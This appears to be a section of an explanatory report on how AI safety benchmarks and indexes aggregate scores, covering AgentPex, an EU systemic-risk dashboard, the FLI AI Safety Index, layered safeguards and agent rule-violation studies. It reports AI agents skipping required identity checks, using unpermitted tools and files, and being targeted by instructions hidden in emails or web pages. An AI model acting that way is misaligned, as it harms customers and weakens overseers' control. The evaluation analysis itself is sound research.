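| Rules on the order of steps (not critical) | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |
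| Skipped a required identity check | 0 | 0 | 7 times |

The model with the highest overall score was the only one that changed customers' accounts without checking who they were. It likely still scored highest partly because AgentPex treats rules about the order of steps, which the paper says include identity checks, as important but not critical. Skipping a check therefore lowers the weighted average but doesn't cap the score the way breaking a critical rule does. Rules about responses are always critical, so minor faults such as overly polite phrasing capped the score of one Claude 3.5 Sonnet run at 85, even though it cancelled the right flights.

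The cap also applies only within a run, and overall scores are averages over runs. Even if each skipped check had occurred in a different run and cut that run's score from o4-mini's average to zero, the model's overall score would have fallen by only about 3 points. Sharma and colleagues advise against using o4-mini where identity checks are critical, but they base this advice on the number of violations, not the overall score.

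Treating every rule as critical, and capping the score whenever one is broken, would make the score nearly useless for telling serious failures from trivial ones. Of the 58 Claude runs that ended with the correct result, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation across all of Claude's runs was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which usually does no harm.

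The tool can also file one rule under two criteria, so a single mistake lowers both. Sharma and colleagues warn that this lowers the overall score too much. With a cap, the choice of category can matter even more, because a step-order rule becomes critical when the tool also files it under responses.

### Average and worst case on an EU dashboard

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, manipulation of large populations, and loss of human control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) scores 18 models on these risks using 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. The researchers rewrite each item in several ways, such as in a more casual style, and also place it in a simulated workplace. A higher score means safer behaviour.

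Readers can switch between an average setting, which uses a model's results on all the altered versions of an item, and a worst-case setting, which uses only its lowest result on each item.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

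Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B are nearly tied on average, but Llama is more than 14 points behind in the worst case. Its behaviour depends more on how someone words a request. Only 5 of the 153 pairs of models change order between the average and the worst case.

The worst-case setting resembles end-to-end success, because a model does well on an item only if it behaves safely on every version. Suppose a model refuses each of five versions of a harmful request 90% of the time, independently. Its average is 90%, but it refuses all five only 59% of the time. The lower figure is more useful if a malicious user can keep rewording a request, while the average better estimates how the model responds to one request of this kind.

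Even the worst-case score is an average, since it takes the mean of each item's lowest result. A model that was completely safe on 95 of 100 items and completely unsafe on the other five would score 95, even if those five were the most dangerous. The overall scores also match an unweighted average of the four risk categories. In the published overview, xAI and Z.ai both get a C+, with scores of 59.6 and 59.3, although xAI is 10 points ahead on cyber-attacks and Z.ai leads by about 5 on loss of control and 7 on manipulation.

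Some of the lowest results may come from altered items that no longer test the same thing. A human rater judged that 83% of 96 sampled alterations preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those to manipulation items did. One faulty version matters more in the worst-case setting, where it can determine the item's score by itself.

### Grading the developers

The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the newest edition (July 2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

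The index converts letter grades to numbers on the US GPA scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. Anthropic has the highest overall score, 2.66 or C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. If six domains were weighted equally, a company with five Bs and an F would score 2.5, higher than OpenAI. With unequal weights, its score could be higher or lower.

The domain results look much worse than the best overall grades. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that no company earned an A in any domain and that all nine are failing to address existential threats, with efforts the index calls "entirely inadequate". The previous edition had the same pattern, with every company getting a D or an F for existential safety while the three leading companies got a C+ or C overall (Fortune, 2025).

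If Anthropic's 2.66 were an equal average of six grades that included an F for existential safety, the other five would have to average about 3.2, slightly better than a B. A company could get the same C+ for mediocre work in every domain or for fairly good work in most domains and a failure to prepare for the most severe outcomes. A reader who saw only the C+ couldn't tell which was the case, though the two would call for very different responses from regulators or customers.

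Overall rankings can also hide a general decline, because a company's rank can improve when its competitors get worse, even if its own practices don't change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. But the index's reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

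### The case for an overall grade

An overall grade can still draw public attention to companies' practices in a way that a long table can't. The Future of Life Institute wants to make those practices visible and comparable, so that reputational pressure pushes the companies towards higher standards. Nine companies and 37 indicators produce 333 results, and few people will read them all. A C+ is easy to report and compare, and news coverage of the index led with the overall grades.

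A strict gate, which would require a company to pass existential safety before anything else earned credit, could weaken that pressure. All nine companies would apparently fail, so the grade would no longer distinguish among them. A company that improved its risk assessment or protected employees who report problems would not raise its grade. Benchmark designers give partial credit for the same reason when no agent finishes a task.

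An average can also be more reliable than the individual grades. Seven reviewers judge the companies from public evidence and the companies' own answers, so each domain grade includes some error. If those errors were independent and equally large, an equally weighted average of six domain grades would have a standard error about 41% that of a single grade. In practice the advantage is probably smaller, because a reviewer who is generous to a company in one domain may be generous in others.

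Missing information could affect all six domains at once. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and the last three are the only ones that failed overall. Their practices may be bad, or the reviewers may have had little evidence of good ones. Refusing to share information counts as a fault on this index, but it's a different fault from having no safeguards. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models for others to download and modify.

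The main danger is that readers will mistake the grade for a measure of how safe a company's products are. eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify the safety of individual models and suggests using them to compare how companies manage risk. A small survey by Emmerson and colleagues gives some reason for concern. After exploring the dashboard, 20 of 21 participants said they understood what its score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent.

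An overall grade is better suited to public comparison than to deciding what to buy or permit, because in those decisions the importance of each criterion depends on the user. *SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model an A with weights chosen for a head of engineering and a D with weights chosen for a head of security. A public scorecard could print the lowest domain grade beside the overall grade. "C+ overall, F for existential safety" still fits in a headline, and it would prevent the most serious misreading, which is that a C+ overall means no domain failed.

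### Barriers that must all fail

Some safety measures work in sequence against the same harm. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request, a filter may block the answer, and a human may stop the resulting action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of attacks get past the model, 50% of those get past the filter, and 1% of those get past the human. These bypass rates average 34%, but the chance that an attack gets past all three is

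0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

The calculation is the same as for an agent's stages, but here passing a stage means that a barrier has failed. Averaging the barriers' failure rates therefore makes the set look more dangerous than it is, and could lead an organisation to reject a design that is much safer than any one of its barriers.

Readers need to know how the barriers are connected to combine the rates. If the same figures were the failure rates of three independent barriers, each against a different harm, the chance of at least one harm would be about 75%.

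| What has to fail | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| All three safeguards in sequence | 0.25% |
| Any one of three independent safeguards | 75% |
| *Average of the three rates* | 34% |

The average also makes it easy to favor the less useful of two improvements, because a small absolute reduction in an already low rate barely changes the average but can greatly reduce the risk. Reducing the model's bypass rate from 50% to 30% would lower the average by almost 7 points and the risk from 0.25% to 0.15%. Reducing the human reviewer's rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the average by only 0.3 points but cut the risk to 0.025%.

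As with standalone stage rates, multiplying the results of separate barrier tests may not give the true risk, because an attack that gets past the model may be unusually likely to get past the filter and the reviewer too. Suppose all three barriers in the example had faced the same full set of attacks, and the reviewer had let through 1% of them. If that 1% had also got past the model and the filter, the overall risk would be 1%, four times the product of the three rates. That is the highest possible risk for this set of attacks, but real attackers may be more skilled than the testers.

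Adding a safeguard can also add new ways to cause harm. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested teams of AI agents on 210 office, medical, financial and other tasks, with some agents assigned to review policy or verify results. The teams followed the rules less well than single agents did. They scored 0.64 out of 1 for using only permitted tools, compared with 0.91 for single agents, and 0.63 for opening only permitted files and records, compared with 0.85. The comparison doesn't measure how many violations the reviewing agents prevented, but it shows that evaluators can't assume an extra agent works as an extra barrier.

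An outcome may also be safe even though a barrier failed. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models against attacks such as instructions hidden in emails or web pages, and found that agents often avoided harm without recognising the attack. The agent might have been distracted by another part of the task or unable to carry out the hidden instruction. *AgentCanary* therefore scores recognition of the attack separately from the outcome.

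A low risk per attack can become large if attackers try repeatedly. If attacks are independent and each has a 0.25% chance of success, at least one of 1,000 would succeed about 92% of the time. It also matters whether an attacker keeps earlier progress, as in the milestone tests of dangerous capabilities. An attacker who had to start again after every failure would need about 700 tries at individual barriers on average, compared with 2 + 2 + 100 = 104 for one who only had to retry the barrier that stopped the last attempt.

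### Misbehaviour at the risky step

Many kinds of harm are possible only after an agent has done part of its task. For example, an agent can't send a payment to the wrong account until it has worked out how to make payments. A weak agent may look safe because it rarely gets that far. The following numbers are invented.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the risky step | 20% | 90% |
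| Share of those runs with misbehaviour | 50% | 20% |
| Share of all runs with misbehaviour | 10% | 18% |
| Share of all runs if the agent reached the step 90% of the time | 45% | 18% |

X misbehaves in fewer runs overall than Y, but far more often when it reaches the risky step. If its developer made it more capable without changing how it behaves at that step, X would misbehave more often overall than Y once it reached the step in more than 36% of runs. If it reached the step in 90% of runs, it would misbehave in 45% of all runs.

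Someone using the agents today would want the rate over all runs, because it estimates how often harm will occur. Someone deciding whether to make X more capable would also need the rate at the risky step. But that rate may change as X improves, because X may face different temptations in the runs it currently can't complete, or may become better at recognising what it shouldn't do. Starting both agents at the risky step would make the comparison fairer, though prepared starts have their usual limits.

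AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, separates refusal from ability in a similar way. It reports one harm score for all requests and another for only those the agent didn't refuse. Suppose one agent refuses 80% of requests and completes 90% of the rest, while another refuses only 20% and completes 20% of the rest. The first completes 18% of all requests and the second completes 16%, so the second looks slightly safer. But if the second became as capable as the first and still refused only 20% of requests, it would complete 72%.

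### Published results at different levels of completion

Liu and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks, but the agents could break rules while doing them. The main safety score averages how well the agents kept to the permitted tools, files and communications. Liu and colleagues also report systems' safety scores when they completed at least 20%, 50% or 80% of a task. All the systems below ran on the same agent software.

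| Model | Safety, all tasks | At least 20% complete | At least 50% complete | At least 80% complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| GLM 5V Turbo | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Kimi looks safer than GLM over all tasks and at the two lower levels of completion, but GLM is well ahead at 80% completion. Gemini's score hardly changes, so its lead doesn't seem to come from leaving tasks unfinished. Anyone who needs completed tasks has good reason to investigate Kimi's late violations before choosing it over GLM.

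These figures suggest, but don't establish, that completing more of a task made Kimi less safe. They come from a sample of the tasks, and the published table doesn't give the sample size for each score. Kimi and GLM may also have reached 80% on different tasks, which would create the same selection problem as comparing late stages. Longer runs also contain more actions, and Liu and colleagues found that violations increased with the number of actions.

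Liu and colleagues' overall score would hide the reversal, since Kimi scores 0.30 and GLM 0.31. The overall score is the safety score multiplied by a weighted average of task completion, valid actions and resistance to disruption, with 70% of the weight on completion. Liu and colleagues call the safety score a "gate", but a low safety score only reduces the overall score in proportion. Claude Opus 4.6, running in its developer's own software, scored 0.29 overall with a safety score of only 0.43, largely because it had the highest completion score, 0.82.

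### When fewer violations look worse

Rabanser and colleagues also publish a score that counts only the tasks with a violation, to separate how severe violations are from how often they happen. The score equals 1 minus the average severity of those violations. Like a conditional success rate, it can fall when the system improves. If an agent commits 16 low-severity and 4 high-severity violations in 100 tasks, and its developer then prevents 15 of the low-severity ones, the average severity of the remaining violations rises and the score falls.

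| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 20 | 5 |
| Average severity of those violations | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Severity score (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Safety score | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The severity score makes the agent look much worse, even though its total harm has fallen and its serious harm has not increased. If the developer prevented every violation, the score would be undefined. Publishing the number of violations at each severity level avoids the problem, and Rabanser and colleagues do this in their customer-service analysis.

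An evaluator might instead try to include capability in the safety score itself. The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues offers this as an option. It combines a model's safety score, s, with its score on a general capability index, c:

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where the reader chooses the weight w. At zero, only behaviour counts. At higher values, a more capable model gets a lower score for the same behaviour, because it could do more damage when it misbehaves.

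This allows low capability to compensate for bad behaviour. With w at one half, a model with a safety score of 40 and a capability score of 20 gets 56.6, the same as a model with scores of 80 and 60. The first behaves much worse but can do less. Equal scores may be a fair estimate of the danger from today's models, but they would be a poor basis for deciding which one to make more capable. The dashboard lets readers set w to zero and see the difference in behaviour.

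Measuring behaviour at the risky step also takes far more runs if agents seldom reach it. Lonkar's formula requires about 2,995 clean tests to support a limit of 0.1% at that step, and all of them would have to reach it. An agent that reached it in 20% of its runs would need about 15,000 runs.
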